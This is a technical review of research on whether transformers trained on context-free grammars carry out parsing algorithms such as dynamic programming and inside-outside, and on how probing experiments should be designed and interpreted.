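A network trained on cfg3f has to work out the labels it stores at the ends of phrases, even though the strings are locally ambiguous. The textbook solution is dynamic programming, which solves each small part of a problem once, stores the answers in a table and builds larger answers from them. Allen-Zhu and Li argue in *Physics of Language Models* that GPT does something similar. Their evidence comes from hidden states and attention, and the evidence from hidden states is stronger.

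### Filling in the table

The string "3 3 1 2" is short enough to parse by hand. These are the rules of cfg3f that matter for it:

- 12 → 9 8
- 9 → 3 3
- 8 → 1 2, or 3 3 1
- 7 → 3 1 2

(Here 12 is a single nonterminal, not a 1 followed by a 2.) The table records which nonterminals can produce each stretch of the string, starting with the shortest.

| Stretch | Positions | Nonterminal that can produce it |
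|---|---|---|
| 3 3 | 1–2 | 9 |
| 3 1 | 2–3 | none |
| 1 2 | 3–4 | 8 |
| 3 3 1 | 1–3 | 8 |
| 3 1 2 | 2–4 | 7 |
| 3 3 1 2 | 1–4 | 12 |

The last row follows from two earlier ones. A 9 can produce the first two symbols, an 8 can produce the other two, and 12 → 9 8 is a rule. To put this in general form, let $\text{DP}(i,j,a)$ be 1 if nonterminal $a$ can produce the symbols from position $i+1$ to position $j$, and 0 if it can't. Then

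$$\text{DP}(i,j,a)=\bigvee_{a\to b\,c}\;\bigvee_{i<k<j}\text{DP}(i,k,b)\wedge \text{DP}(k,j,c)$$

where $\vee$ means "or" and $\wedge$ means "and". The formula tries every rule for $a$ and every place $k$ to cut the stretch in two. Rules with three symbols on the right work the same way but need two cuts.

Two entries in the table are correct but don't lead to a parse of the whole string. An 8 covering "3 3 1" leaves the final 2 over, and a 7 covering "3 1 2" leaves the first 3 over. The method keeps every entry at first, because which ones are useful depends on the longer stretches. This is practical because a string of 247 symbols, the median length for cfg3f, has only 30,628 stretches.

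Allen-Zhu and Li call the entries on the correct tree the "backbone" of the table. In the example, these are the 9, the second 8 (over "1 2") and the 12. A program can fill in the table in a huge number of orders and skip many entries, but it can't skip the backbone.

### Where GPT could keep the table

Linear probes find a phrase's label in the hidden state at or next to the phrase's last symbol. In the example, the state at position 2 would contain the 9, and the state at position 4 would contain both the 8 and the 12, which belong to different levels. A phrase starts right after the previous boundary on the same level, so its start doesn't have to be stored separately. The states at the boundaries therefore contain the whole backbone.

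The network also has to combine entries. To compute the 12 at position 4, it needs the 8, which is already at that position, and the 9, which is at position 2. Attention would have to fetch the 9, so the end of each phrase should attend to the end of the phrase before it.

Generating a string takes a second table, which records what may come next. Let $\text{DP}_2(j,a)$ be 1 if $a$ can follow the first $j$ symbols. If $b$ can follow the first $i$ symbols, $c$ can produce the stretch from there to $j$, and $b \to c\,a$ is a rule, then $a$ can come next:

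$$\text{DP}_2(i,b)\wedge\text{DP}(i,j,c)\;\Rightarrow\;\text{DP}_2(j,a)$$

Suppose a 12 is due at the start of the example. After "3 3" the network has a complete 9, so an 8 can follow. To infer this at position 2, the network needs the information that a 12 was due, which belongs to the position where the previous larger phrase ended. This second table therefore requires attention between neighbouring boundaries on different levels.

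### What the attention measurements found

Results 6 to 9 in Allen-Zhu and Li's paper concern attention. According to Result 6, the attention weight from one position to another depends mostly on the distance between them, even in the original GPT-2 design, which encodes only absolute positions. Some heads concentrate on short distances and others on long ones.

Raw attention weights would therefore be misleading. The nearest phrase boundary is often close by, so a head that prefers nearby positions would seem to prefer boundaries as well. To remove this effect, Allen-Zhu and Li calculated the average weight at each distance, separately for every head in every layer, and subtracted it:

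$$B_{j\to i}=A_{j\to i}-\bar{A}_{j-i}$$

Here $A_{j\to i}$ is the weight that position $j$ gives to position $i$ in a particular string, and $\bar{A}_{j-i}$ is the head's average weight at that distance. Suppose a head's average weight at distance two is 0.10. If position 4 gives position 2 a weight of 0.35 in "3 3 1 2", then $B$ is $0.35 - 0.10 = 0.25$, and distance can't explain this extra attention.

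The remaining three results describe the average of $B$ over many strings:

- Attention favours positions where a phrase ends, and drops off quickly at the positions around them (Result 7).
- It is strongest when both positions are phrase ends on the same level. Shifting either one by a single position weakens it (Result 8).
- Among phrase ends, it favours the nearest one and gets weaker as more phrases come in between. This also holds for phrase ends on different levels (Result 9).

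The measurements show that the labels are at the boundaries and that attention between neighbouring boundaries is stronger than distance alone would explain, which is the pattern the two tables require. We can only infer that this attention carries the labels and that the network then combines them according to the grammar's rules. An attention weight shows how much one position draws on another, but not which part of the hidden state it passes on. Averages can't show whether the network retrieves a label at every step that requires one.

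Allen-Zhu and Li acknowledge part of this gap. They say that finding the exact version of the algorithm is nearly impossible, and conclude only that GPT largely mimics some version of dynamic programming.

Their simplified network with fixed attention is a reason for more caution, because its attention can't favour phrase ends, yet the full linear probe recovers the labels from it about as well as from the others. A network can evidently compute the labels without the attention pattern in Results 7 to 9, although the pattern may still help it generate valid strings.

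### The inside-outside algorithm

The table above contains only yes-or-no answers, but predicting symbols well requires probabilities. The inside-outside algorithm is the version of this method for probabilistic grammars. Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) asked in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* whether networks like BERT, which fill in hidden words, carry out this algorithm.

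The inside probability $\alpha(i,j,a)$ is the chance that $a$ produces exactly the stretch from $i+1$ to $j$. Its formula has the same form as the one for DP, with sums and products in place of "or" and "and":

$$\alpha(i,j,a)=\sum_{a\to b\,c}\;\sum_{i<k<j}P(a\to b\,c)\;\alpha(i,k,b)\;\alpha(k,j,c)$$

The outside probability $\beta(i,j,a)$ is the chance that the grammar produces everything around the stretch, with an $a$ filling the gap. The algorithm calculates it from the top of the tree downwards. The phrase $a$ can be the right or the left part of a larger phrase $b$, so there are two sums:

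$$\beta(i,j,a)=\sum_{b\to c\,a}\sum_{k<i}P(b\to c\,a)\,\alpha(k,i,c)\,\beta(k,j,b)+\sum_{b\to a\,c}\sum_{k>j}P(b\to a\,c)\,\alpha(j,k,c)\,\beta(i,k,b)$$

Multiplying $\alpha$ by $\beta$ and dividing by the probability of the whole string gives the chance that the tree has an $a$ over that stretch.

In cfg3f, the symbols 12, 9 and 8 have three rules each, so each rule has a probability of 1/3. If 12 is the root, the probability of "3 3 1 2" is 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/27. The 9 over "3 3" has an inside probability of 1/3 and an outside probability of 1/9. Their product is 1/27, the same as for the whole string, so the 9 is certain to be in the tree. The 7 over "3 1 2" has an inside probability of 1/4, but its outside probability is 0 because no rule can use the leftover 3. The outside step eliminates entries like this, which cannot be part of a parse of the whole string.

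The outside probabilities can also be used to predict a hidden word. At that word's position, they depend only on the other words and show how likely each part of speech is. Multiplying them by the chance that each part of speech produces a given word, and adding up the results, gives the correct odds for that word. Zhao and colleagues prove that no method predicts hidden words better on text from a probabilistic context-free grammar. Training therefore favors networks that compute these quantities, but it equally favors any other computation that gives the same predictions.

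### A transformer that runs it, and transformers that were trained

Zhao and colleagues also constructed a transformer that carries out the algorithm exactly. Each layer handles stretches of one length. The earlier layers compute the inside probabilities, working from short stretches to long, and the later layers compute the outside probabilities, working from long to short. The state at each position stores the probabilities of all stretches that start or end there. For 25-word sentences and a grammar from the Penn Treebank with 1,600 nonterminals, the transformer needs about 50 layers, 1,600 heads per layer and 80,000 numbers per position, whereas the base version of BERT has 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and 768 numbers per position.

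A smaller version keeps only the 20 most common phrase symbols and 45 part-of-speech symbols, and compresses the calculations further. It needs 15 heads and, for 25 words, 1,275 numbers per position. Its trees have an unlabelled F1 of 71.3, compared with 78.8 for the exact algorithm. Its width is realistic, but it still needs 51 layers, about four times as many as BERT.

These constructions show what a transformer can represent. To see what networks learn in training, Zhao and colleagues trained them to fill in hidden words in sentences generated from the grammar. The sentences follow English syntax but have no meaning, so a probe can't use meaning to predict the tree.

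They ran two tests. In the first, a probe predicted how the depth of the tree changes from word to word, which is enough to rebuild the tree. In the second, a probe took the states of the first and last words of a stretch and predicted the probability that the inside-outside algorithm gives to that stretch being a phrase. They used a linear probe and one with a hidden layer of 16 units. The table shows results for networks with 12 heads per layer. The F1 scores are for generated sentences, and the correlations with the algorithm's probabilities are for treebank sentences.

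| Layers in the network | Tree F1, linear | 2-word stretches, linear | 2-word stretches, hidden layer | 10-word stretches, linear | 10-word stretches, hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.2 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 70.0 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| 12 | 71.3 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.77 |

Even with the true grammar, the algorithm gets an F1 of only 81.6 on the generated sentences, because many of them are ambiguous. Trees recovered from the input vectors, before any layer has processed them, score below 41. Training therefore put a lot of phrase structure into the network's states.

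Zhao and colleagues conclude that the networks carry out a form of approximate parsing related to the inside-outside algorithm. The results for the small networks make this less convincing. A single layer cannot build up results for long stretches of a sentence from shorter ones step by step, yet the one-layer network gets most of the correlation, and the three-layer network is nearly as good as the twelve-layer one. Many of the algorithm's results must be predictable from simpler cues, so a high correlation is weak evidence that the network runs the algorithm.

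The evidence that these probabilities are encoded linearly is also limited to short stretches. For stretches of ten words, the linear probe explains about a quarter of the variation (0.51 squared), while the probe with a hidden layer explains nearly 60%. The linear probe is at a disadvantage here, as with links between words, because it can't compute whether the two states fit together.

At least for trees, the linear probe is more trustworthy than the probe with a hidden layer, which is better at learning labels unrelated to syntax. As a control, Zhao and colleagues gave each word in the vocabulary a random label. On states from the sixth layer, the probe with a hidden layer learned these labels with 65.3% accuracy, compared with 60.8% for the linear probe. On the real task of predicting tree depth, it led by only about one point.

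### Can attention patterns be trusted?

The case for dynamic programming in GPT relies partly on attention patterns that look right for the algorithm. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) warn against inferring an algorithm from such patterns. They studied Dyck languages, which consist of properly nested brackets of several types, such as "[()]". The obvious way to process them is with a stack. Each open bracket goes on top, and the next closing bracket has to match the one on top. A transformer could imitate this by always attending to the last unmatched open bracket.

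Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can generate languages of matched brackets while attending equally to every earlier position. The first layer computes the type and depth of each bracket. In the second layer, the vectors for matching brackets cancel, so the sum of all the vectors leaves only the unmatched brackets. After "( [ ]", for instance, only the "(" is left, so the next closing bracket has to be ")".

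Trained networks also varied in their attention patterns. Wen and colleagues trained transformers with two layers and one head on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two types of bracket and at most four levels of nesting. All of them chose the right closing bracket at least 97% of the time, but most of their attention patterns didn't look like a stack. The patterns of networks that were trained identically except for their random starting weights differed by an average of 2.20 (the sum of squared differences for one test string), compared with 2.85 for patterns drawn at random.

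An attention pattern that looks meaningful can be irrelevant to the network's task. Wen and colleagues trained some networks to copy strings of brackets, and in one of them the attention seemed to pick out the closing brackets. This pattern has nothing to do with copying, which the network can do by passing each position's own vector through unchanged.

The objection does weaken the argument about GPT. Allen-Zhu and Li trained each network only once, so we can't tell from their results whether a GPT with different starting weights would develop the same attention. Their network with fixed attention also closely resembles the uniform attention in the proof, since it encodes the labels without attending specifically to boundaries.

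The objection applies less well in two other respects. Wen and colleagues criticise methods that look at one component in isolation, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li combine attention with labels found in the hidden states. Brackets also allow a shortcut that cfg3f probably doesn't. A closing bracket immediately identifies its partner's type, so pairs can cancel one at a time. In cfg3f no symbol marks the end of a phrase, so it is hard to see what would cancel.

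Wen and colleagues also found attention informative. Their theory predicts that a network will handle strings of any length only if matched pairs have no effect on later predictions. Adding a training penalty that encouraged this improved the networks' performance on strings of 400 to 500 brackets. They had identified this useful property of attention in advance from theory, rather than from its resemblance to a stack. Results 7 to 9 have a similar basis, because dynamic programming predicts which positions should attend to each other. I think they are reasonable evidence that GPT uses neighbouring boundaries, but not that it follows the recurrence. Testing that would require changing a stored label and checking whether the labels of larger phrases change with it.

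### How many layers does parsing take?

Zhao and colleagues' construction needs more layers for longer sentences. At the median length of cfg3f it would need nearly 500, while the GPT networks had 12. Two theoretical papers from 2026 describe transformers that need far fewer layers, but each design has a drawback.

| Construction | Grammars | Layers grow with | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Any probabilistic context-free grammar | Sentence length | One head per nonterminal |
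| Nandakumar and colleagues | Fixed depth, all rules for a symbol equally long | Depth of the grammar | One head per tree shape |

Nandakumar and colleagues work through the tree level by level instead of by span length. In each layer, an attention head gathers the children of a phrase, and the feed-forward network looks up the matching rule and writes the parent's label into a separate coordinate. The labels of lower levels stay in their own coordinates, so each level has its own linear subspace.

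A grammar of this type with six levels of rules would need six ordinary transformer layers, followed by 37 purely feed-forward ones that work out the possible next symbols. The construction has a separate head for every possible tree shape, and the shape already specifies where the phrases end, so it never has to find a phrase boundary. It therefore shows what a transformer can represent, but not how a trained GPT finds the boundaries.

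In *Context-free Recognition with Transformers*, Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026) study how a transformer can decide whether a string belongs to a given context-free language. They consider context-free languages in general, including those with strings of unlimited length. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can't do this for all such languages unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. They therefore let the network repeat some of its layers, and they add blank positions to the end of the input as working space.

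They prove that the number of repetitions only has to grow with the logarithm of the string's length $N$. The method cuts the tree in the middle instead of building it up from the bottom. Every tree has a node whose removal leaves pieces no more than half the size of the original, so a few rounds of cutting reduce even a large tree to single steps. This requires a new kind of table entry, for a phrase with a gap in it. In the example, one such entry records that a 12 can produce "3 3" followed by an 8, whatever the 8 produces.

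There are about $N^4$ entries with gaps, because each entry has two ends and its gap has two more. The network may have to try $N^2$ places to cut each entry, so it needs about $N^6$ blank positions, which is more than 200 trillion for 247 symbols. If no string has more than one tree, $N^3$ blank positions are enough, or about 15 million for 247 symbols, but the number of repetitions then grows with the square of the logarithm of $N$. Ambiguity requires more blank positions because the network has to allow for many ways of building the same phrase.

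The impossibility result applies when strings can be arbitrarily long and the network's size is fixed. Strings in cfg3f have a maximum length, so GPT's success on them doesn't conflict with the result.

Jerad and colleagues also trained small networks. One task was to evaluate logical formulas with the operator written last, for which repeating layers should be enough according to their theory. The best of five runs reached 75% accuracy with repeated layers and 67% without. For palindromes, repetition alone didn't help, and adding blank positions raised accuracy from 68% to 72%. These scores are far below the perfect accuracy that the constructions guarantee, so a transformer that can represent a parsing method won't necessarily learn it through training.

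### How much data it takes to learn the rules

The constructions above all start from a known grammar, but a network has to learn the rules from examples. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* offers a theory of how it could do so. The learner receives strings and the symbol at the top of each string's tree, and has to predict that symbol for new strings. The grammars have $L$ levels of randomly chosen rules and $v$ symbols on each level. Every nonterminal has $m_2$ rules with two symbols on the right-hand side and $m_3$ with three.

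The theory relies on correlations between the top symbol and small groups of neighbouring symbols. Suppose a 9 can produce either "3 3" or "1 1". The top symbol influences both pairs only through the 9, so both should be correlated with it in the same way. A learner can group pairs by these correlations, treat each group as a nonterminal, and repeat this one level up.

Local ambiguity makes the parse harder to compute, because a pair of symbols that forms a phrase in one place may elsewhere be part of a group of three or lie across a phrase boundary. Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart prove that genuine pairs can still be distinguished if each level has enough symbols. To identify groups of three, the learner first has to subtract the correlations that come from the pairs inside them.

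The amount of data needed is the number of strings at which these correlations become visible above random noise:

$$P^*\simeq \left(\frac{p_2^2}{2}\right)^{1-L} v\,m_3\,m_2^{\,L-1}$$

Here $p_2$ is the probability that a nonterminal uses a two-symbol rule. If there are three levels, and the rules use a fixed share of all possible pairs and triples, then $m_2$ grows in proportion to $v$ and $m_3$ to $v^2$. The number of strings required grows as $v^5$, so doubling the number of symbols per level requires 32 times as many strings. Learning each string separately would require far more.

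The theory predicts how much data one kind of task requires. In experiments with convolutional networks and a transformer, the amount needed grew as predicted, and training could succeed with about that much. But it is only a conjecture that networks learn by the same steps, since the proofs cover the sorting procedure and not how training adjusts weights. The networks also learned from the top symbols, which GPT never receives. Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart expect similar correlations to matter when a network predicts the next symbol, but they haven't worked out how much data that would take.

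They also tested a network designed around the parsing table, with separate filters for two-symbol and three-symbol rules. With three levels of rules, this network needed far fewer examples than the transformer, and the ordinary convolutional network needed a number in between. A transformer can evidently learn to parse without a table built into its design, but it needs more data.

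## Does a successful probe show that the model has learned the tree and uses it?

A linear probe can recover almost every label in a cfg3f tree, and linear probes on translation encoders do well on supertags and link types. But a probe learns its task from annotated trees, so it might supply some of the syntax itself. And even if the hidden states contain the tree, the later parts of the network may not use it. Researchers check the first possibility by testing what the probe can do without help from grammar or word meaning, and the second by changing the hidden states and seeing whether the network's output changes.

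### Can the probe memorise the answers?

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave probes a task that has nothing to do with grammar. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels, which it kept wherever it appeared. "Bark" might always be labelled a comma and "gate" a past-tense verb. The random labels were about as frequent as the real ones, so guessing was equally easy in both tasks. Because a network's training could not have encoded these labels, a probe that predicts them must have memorised them word by word.

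Hewitt and Liang call this a control task. They define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on real parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task. The table shows their results in per cent for the first layer of ELMo.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
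| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to the linear probe raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real labels and by 21.6 points on the random ones. This increases the number of weights from about 46,000 to about 1.07 million, and the extra capacity mostly helps the probe memorise labels rather than predict grammar. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units barely lowers accuracy on the real labels. Dropout, which hides random parts of the input during training and is the most common way to restrain a probe, made these non-linear probes slightly less selective.

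The linear probe's selectivity of 26 reflects how much the probe could memorise. It may memorise less than that when ELMo's vectors already separate nouns from verbs, so more than 26 points of its accuracy may come from ELMo.

Links between words are harder to test this way. The control task for links picks at random whether a word always attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A bilinear probe, which multiplies two hidden states through one trained matrix, found 89.0% of the real links and 82.4% of the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer found 92.3% and 93.0%, so it did slightly better on the random links. After Hewitt and Liang tuned both kinds of probe for selectivity, the best non-linear probe still found more real links than the best bilinear one. They conclude that a bilinear function may be unable to extract some information about trees.

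Most of the translation experiments predate control tasks, and none of those described above reports one. This objection applies most strongly to non-linear results, such as the ancestor labels of Blevins and colleagues, but it can also apply to linear probes. The largest linear probe Belinkov and colleagues used had about five million weights, nearly five times as many as the one-hidden-layer probe in the table.

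However, a probe that memorises one label per word can do little better than the most-frequent-label baseline. On English supertags, the linear probe on the translation encoder beat that baseline by about 20 points, and this gain must come from context. The probe could still have memorised combinations of neighbouring words, but Zhang and Bowman's experiment makes this less likely. When the probe was trained on only 1% of the annotations, its accuracy fell far less with their translation encoder than with an untrained one.

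Control tasks also complicate comparisons between layers. The linear probe tagged parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may look better only because the identity of each word is easier to read there. The same could be true of translation encoders in which part-of-speech accuracy peaks in an early layer. This explanation can't easily account for the rise in accuracy on higher ancestor labels with depth, since word identity should be harder to read in the deeper layers.

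A control task of this kind would be pointless for cfg3f. The strings contain only three different symbols, so any probe could memorise a random label for each, and doing so would hardly help it find the tree. The untrained network is a better comparison for cfg3f. Generated English has a larger vocabulary, so the control task that Zhao and colleagues ran on their networks makes sense.

### The sentence already contains its tree

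Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a good probe should be weak. They treat probing as a way to measure mutual information, the number of bits by which one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If $T$ is a grammatical label and $R$ the hidden states, it is

$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R)$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and $H(T\mid R)$ is what remains once the hidden states are given.

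A network computes its hidden states $R$ from the sentence $S$, and no computation can add information about the tree $T$, so $I(T;R)\le I(T;S)$. Different sentences almost certainly give different hidden states, since each state is a list of real numbers. One could therefore in principle recover the sentence from the states, so $I(T;S)\le I(T;R)$. Together, these inequalities imply that the hidden states contain exactly as much information about the tree as the sentence does.

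The same reasoning applies to a translation encoder, an autoencoder and practically any network with random weights. Shi and colleagues had made a similar point about their autoencoder, from which one could recover the sentence and then parse it. If this is right, asking whether an encoder *contains* the tree is almost pointless, because a perfect probe would measure how much information a sentence carries about its grammar and would give the same result for every network.

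Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train. They also think selectivity penalises the wrong thing, because the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, and memorising words is a large part of knowing a language.

Pimentel and colleagues used deep, non-linear probes to compare a multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. For English dependency labels, the initial uncertainty was 4.48 bits per word. FastText reduced it to 1.00 bits and BERT to 0.45. The difference of 0.55 bits is 12% of the initial uncertainty, the largest gain in any of the 11 languages. Pimentel and colleagues consider this modest, but it is more than half of the uncertainty that remained with fastText. That is arguably the fairer comparison, since only the remaining uncertainty required the rest of the sentence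 to resolve.

For parts of speech, BERT did better in only five languages. In theory it can never do worse, because its states also determine which word they belong to. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative results to limited training data, which made some of the information hard for the probe to learn to use. So even a powerful probe measures how easy the information is to extract, and they recommend that future work define ease of extraction precisely.

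I think this argument leaves the claim of linear encoding intact, because that claim is about ease of extraction, namely that a single matrix is enough. High scores from powerful probes, such as the tree-writing decoder that Shi and colleagues trained on 8 million trees, mean much less by themselves. Comparing encoders with the same probe and annotations is still informative, because it shows which encoder makes the syntax easier to extract.

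### Measuring ease in bits

Voita and Titov (2020) had already described one such measure in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. They imagine two people who both have the hidden states, but only one has the grammatical labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. The easier the labels are to predict from the states, the shorter the message can be.

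In one version, she sends the labels in portions. The first portion, 0.1% of the data, costs $\log_2 K$ bits per label, where $K$ is the number of possible labels. Both people then train the same probe on what she has sent so far, and she uses its predictions to encode the next portion. A label to which the probe gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of one half and about 0.15 bits for 0.9. They retrain the probe after every portion. The total is

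$$L=n_1\log_2 K+\sum_{k=2}^{m}\;\sum_{j\in B_k}-\log_2 q_{k-1}(y_j\mid h_j)$$

where $n_1$ is the number of labels in the first portion, $m$ the number of portions, and $B_k$ the set of words in portion $k$. Word $j$ has the label $y_j$ and the hidden state $h_j$, and $q_{k-1}$ is the probability given by the probe trained on the first $k-1$ portions. A regular pattern shows up after a few examples and makes all the later labels cheap. Random labels stay expensive because every new word has a label that the probe couldn't have predicted. A second version charges for the probe's weights directly and then for the labels.

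The table compares real parts of speech with Hewitt and Liang's random labels, using ELMo and a probe with two hidden layers. The lengths come from the version that includes the probe's weights in the total.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real (%) | Accuracy, random (%) | Length, real (kilobits) | Length, random (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (input vectors) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 |
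| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 |

Sending the 950,028 labels without any learning would take about 5,200 kilobits. On layer 0, the random labels give higher accuracy than the real ones but a much longer message, so they would seem better encoded if we looked only at accuracy. Their accuracy was higher for eight of the ten probe designs that Voita and Titov tried on that layer, but the message for the real labels was shorter for all ten.

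The method also removes units that the probe doesn't need. For layer 1, only 55 and 35 of the 1,000 units in each hidden layer remained for the real labels, compared with 272 and 260 for the random ones. This answers part of the objection to control tasks. Researchers don't need to forbid memorising or choose a weak probe in advance, because memorising makes the message longer.

Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a version that had random weights above the input vectors. For phrase labels, the portion-by-portion message was 1,149 kilobits with the input vectors, 1,081 with the random network's first layer and 570 with the trained one. Training therefore accounts for nearly all the saving. The random network does better when the message length includes the probe's weights (877 kilobits, compared with 603 for the trained one), so the size of the gap depends on the method. For the labels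 of known dependency links, the random network provides about two thirds of the saving with either method. High accuracy on link labels is therefore weaker evidence of learned syntax than high accuracy on phrase labels.

Description length measures how easily a probe can extract information, not whether the information is encoded linearly, because a non-linear probe can also give a short description. None of the translation or grammar studies discussed above computes it, but Voita and Titov point out that Zhang and Bowman measured the same thing indirectly by training probes on less annotated data. Translation encoders did well by that measure.

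### Parsing nonsense

A probe can also guess links from what words mean. Given "dogs", "gate" and "bark" in any order, most people would guess that the dogs are barking. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* removes these clues by replacing words in an English treebank with invented ones that have the right endings, much as Lewis Carroll did in "Jabberwocky". "The dogs near the gate bark" might become "The blicks near the dax strell". The trees stay the same, and probes trained on normal sentences have to parse the new ones.

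This test used two probes on the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a later variant of BERT). They were the structural probe and the simple parser that uses the same matrix but is trained to make the correct tree the shortest. The parser's UUAS fell by 15.4 points on average. With BERT, its UUAS was still 20.4 points higher than with vectors that represent only the word and its position.

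The structural probe's score was the correlation between predicted and true distances. BERT's lead over a baseline that always picks the most common links for a given sentence length shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, just below the 0.584 for a chain linking each word to the next.

It isn't clear how much of the fall comes from lost meaning. The networks had never seen the invented words, so these words may have produced unusual hidden states that disrupted both the network and the probe. The paper draws no conclusion about how much syntax the models encode. It recommends training the probes on nonsense as well, which would have required more invented words than were available.

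Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, avoided unfamiliar words. They replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with real words that occur elsewhere in the treebank in the same syntactic context. Each replacement had the same part of speech, the same relation to its head and the same kinds of dependents as the original. "The dogs near the gate bark" could become "The spoons near the idea vote". Extra rules for each language handled details such as the choice between "a" and "an".

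They then tested DepProbe, the linear probe that produces directed, labelled trees. They again trained the probe on ordinary sentences. The table shows the percentage of words with both the right head and the right label, and how many percentage points this fell on the altered sentences. Multilingual BERT reads in both directions, while mGPT, a multilingual language model, reads left to right.

| Language | BERT, original | BERT, fall | mGPT, original | mGPT, fall |
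|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 55.5 | 8.3 | 53.4 | 13.5 |
| English | 67.9 | 4.1 | 52.2 | 6.5 |
| French | 70.4 | 4.3 | 64.0 | 6.7 |
| German | 80.2 | 4.0 | 79.9 | 8.1 |
| Russian | 69.2 | 3.1 | 69.6 | 6.0 |

These linear probes keep most of their accuracy on the altered sentences, so they can't be relying mainly on which words usually go together. Even the modest drops may overstate the role of meaning, because the probe sometimes had to parse an ungrammatical sentence. Human judges considered only 73% of a sample of the altered German sentences grammatical, 78% of the English ones and 87% of the French ones. In every language, accuracy fell more for finding the head than for finding the label. Arps and colleagues think labels are easier to predict from the words themselves.

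The networks trained on cfg3f pass this test by design, because the symbols 1, 2 and 3 have no meaning. The translation studies described above all used normal sentences. One reason to expect translation encoders to pass too is that, as Chang and Rafferty found, they parse best when a sentence contains explicit grammatical cues such as "to", which would remain if the content words were replaced.

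### Rebuilding the hidden state from its ingredients

A newer method reverses the direction of probing. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, predict the hidden state from a list of known features of the word and its sentence. They call this an encoding probe. It is a linear regression, and its score is the share of variation in the hidden states that it fails to explain:

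$$UV=\frac{SS_{\text{res}}}{SS_{\text{tot}}}=1-R^2$$

Here $SS_{\text{res}}$ is the sum of the squared errors and $SS_{\text{tot}}$ is the total variation. They then leave out one group of features and repeat the regression. If all the features leave 40% of the variation unexplained, and all except syntax leave 45%, syntax explains 5 percentage points of the variation that the other features don't, even though parts of speech and words are closely related.

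In BERT and two versions of the speech model wav2vec 2, removing the syntactic features always made the reconstruction of the hidden states worse, and removing the words made it worse still. So these models' hidden states reflect something about syntax that a context-free word vector doesn't provide. But the syntactic features also included the word's position and the sentence's length, so some of their contribution may come from word order rather than the tree.

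The method can also reveal information that is easy to find but explains little of the variation in the hidden state. In a version of wav2vec 2 trained to identify speakers, a normal probe could still recognise speech sounds from the top layers with better than chance accuracy. But leaving the sounds out of the encoding probe made almost no difference in those layers, because speaker identity explained nearly all the variation.

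A feature can also explain a lot of variation without affecting the output, and Shen and colleagues stress that their method can't establish causation. They didn't test translation encoders in these experiments. A network trained on cfg3f would be a good candidate for the method, because the experimenter knows the exact symbol, position and label at every level without needing an automatic parser.

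### Erasing what the probe found

A direct way to check whether a network uses a property is to remove the property from the hidden state and run the rest of the network. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. They trained a linear probe to predict a property and then removed the directions it used. For a single direction $w$ of length one, this means

$$h'=h-(w\cdot h)\,w$$

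If $h$ is (3, 4) and the probe uses only the first number, $h'$ is (0, 4). The second number may also encode the property, so they trained a new probe on what was left and repeated the step until no linear probe beat guessing the most common label by more than one point.

Removing directions can damage the network regardless of what information they contain, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions as a control. The table shows the percentage of words BERT predicted correctly after each removal. With nothing removed, BERT was right about 94% of the time when the word was visible in the input and about 57% when it was hidden.

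| Erased property | Visible, property erased | Visible, random directions | Hidden, property erased | Hidden, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 7.1 | 12.3 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Detailed part of speech | 12.3 | 56.5 | 6.0 | 24.7 |
| Broad part of speech | 61.9 | 89.7 | 33.3 | 54.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 94.2 | 93.8 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
| End of a phrase | 94.3 | 93.9 | 56.2 | 57.3 |

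The results for parts of speech are convincing. Erasing part-of-speech information from BERT's representations harms its predictions far more than erasing random directions does, so the predictions depend on that information or on something closely tied to it.

The huge drop for dependency labels is much less informative. With visible words, the method removed 738 directions from a 768-dimensional hidden state, and removing 738 random directions was nearly as harmful. With hidden words, the two removals were equally harmful. Elazar and colleagues also gave the network the correct label back and retrained its output layer, to check whether only the label was missing. For visible words, accuracy recovered to only 74%, compared with 93% for detailed parts of speech, so erasing the dependency labels had clearly removed other information as well.

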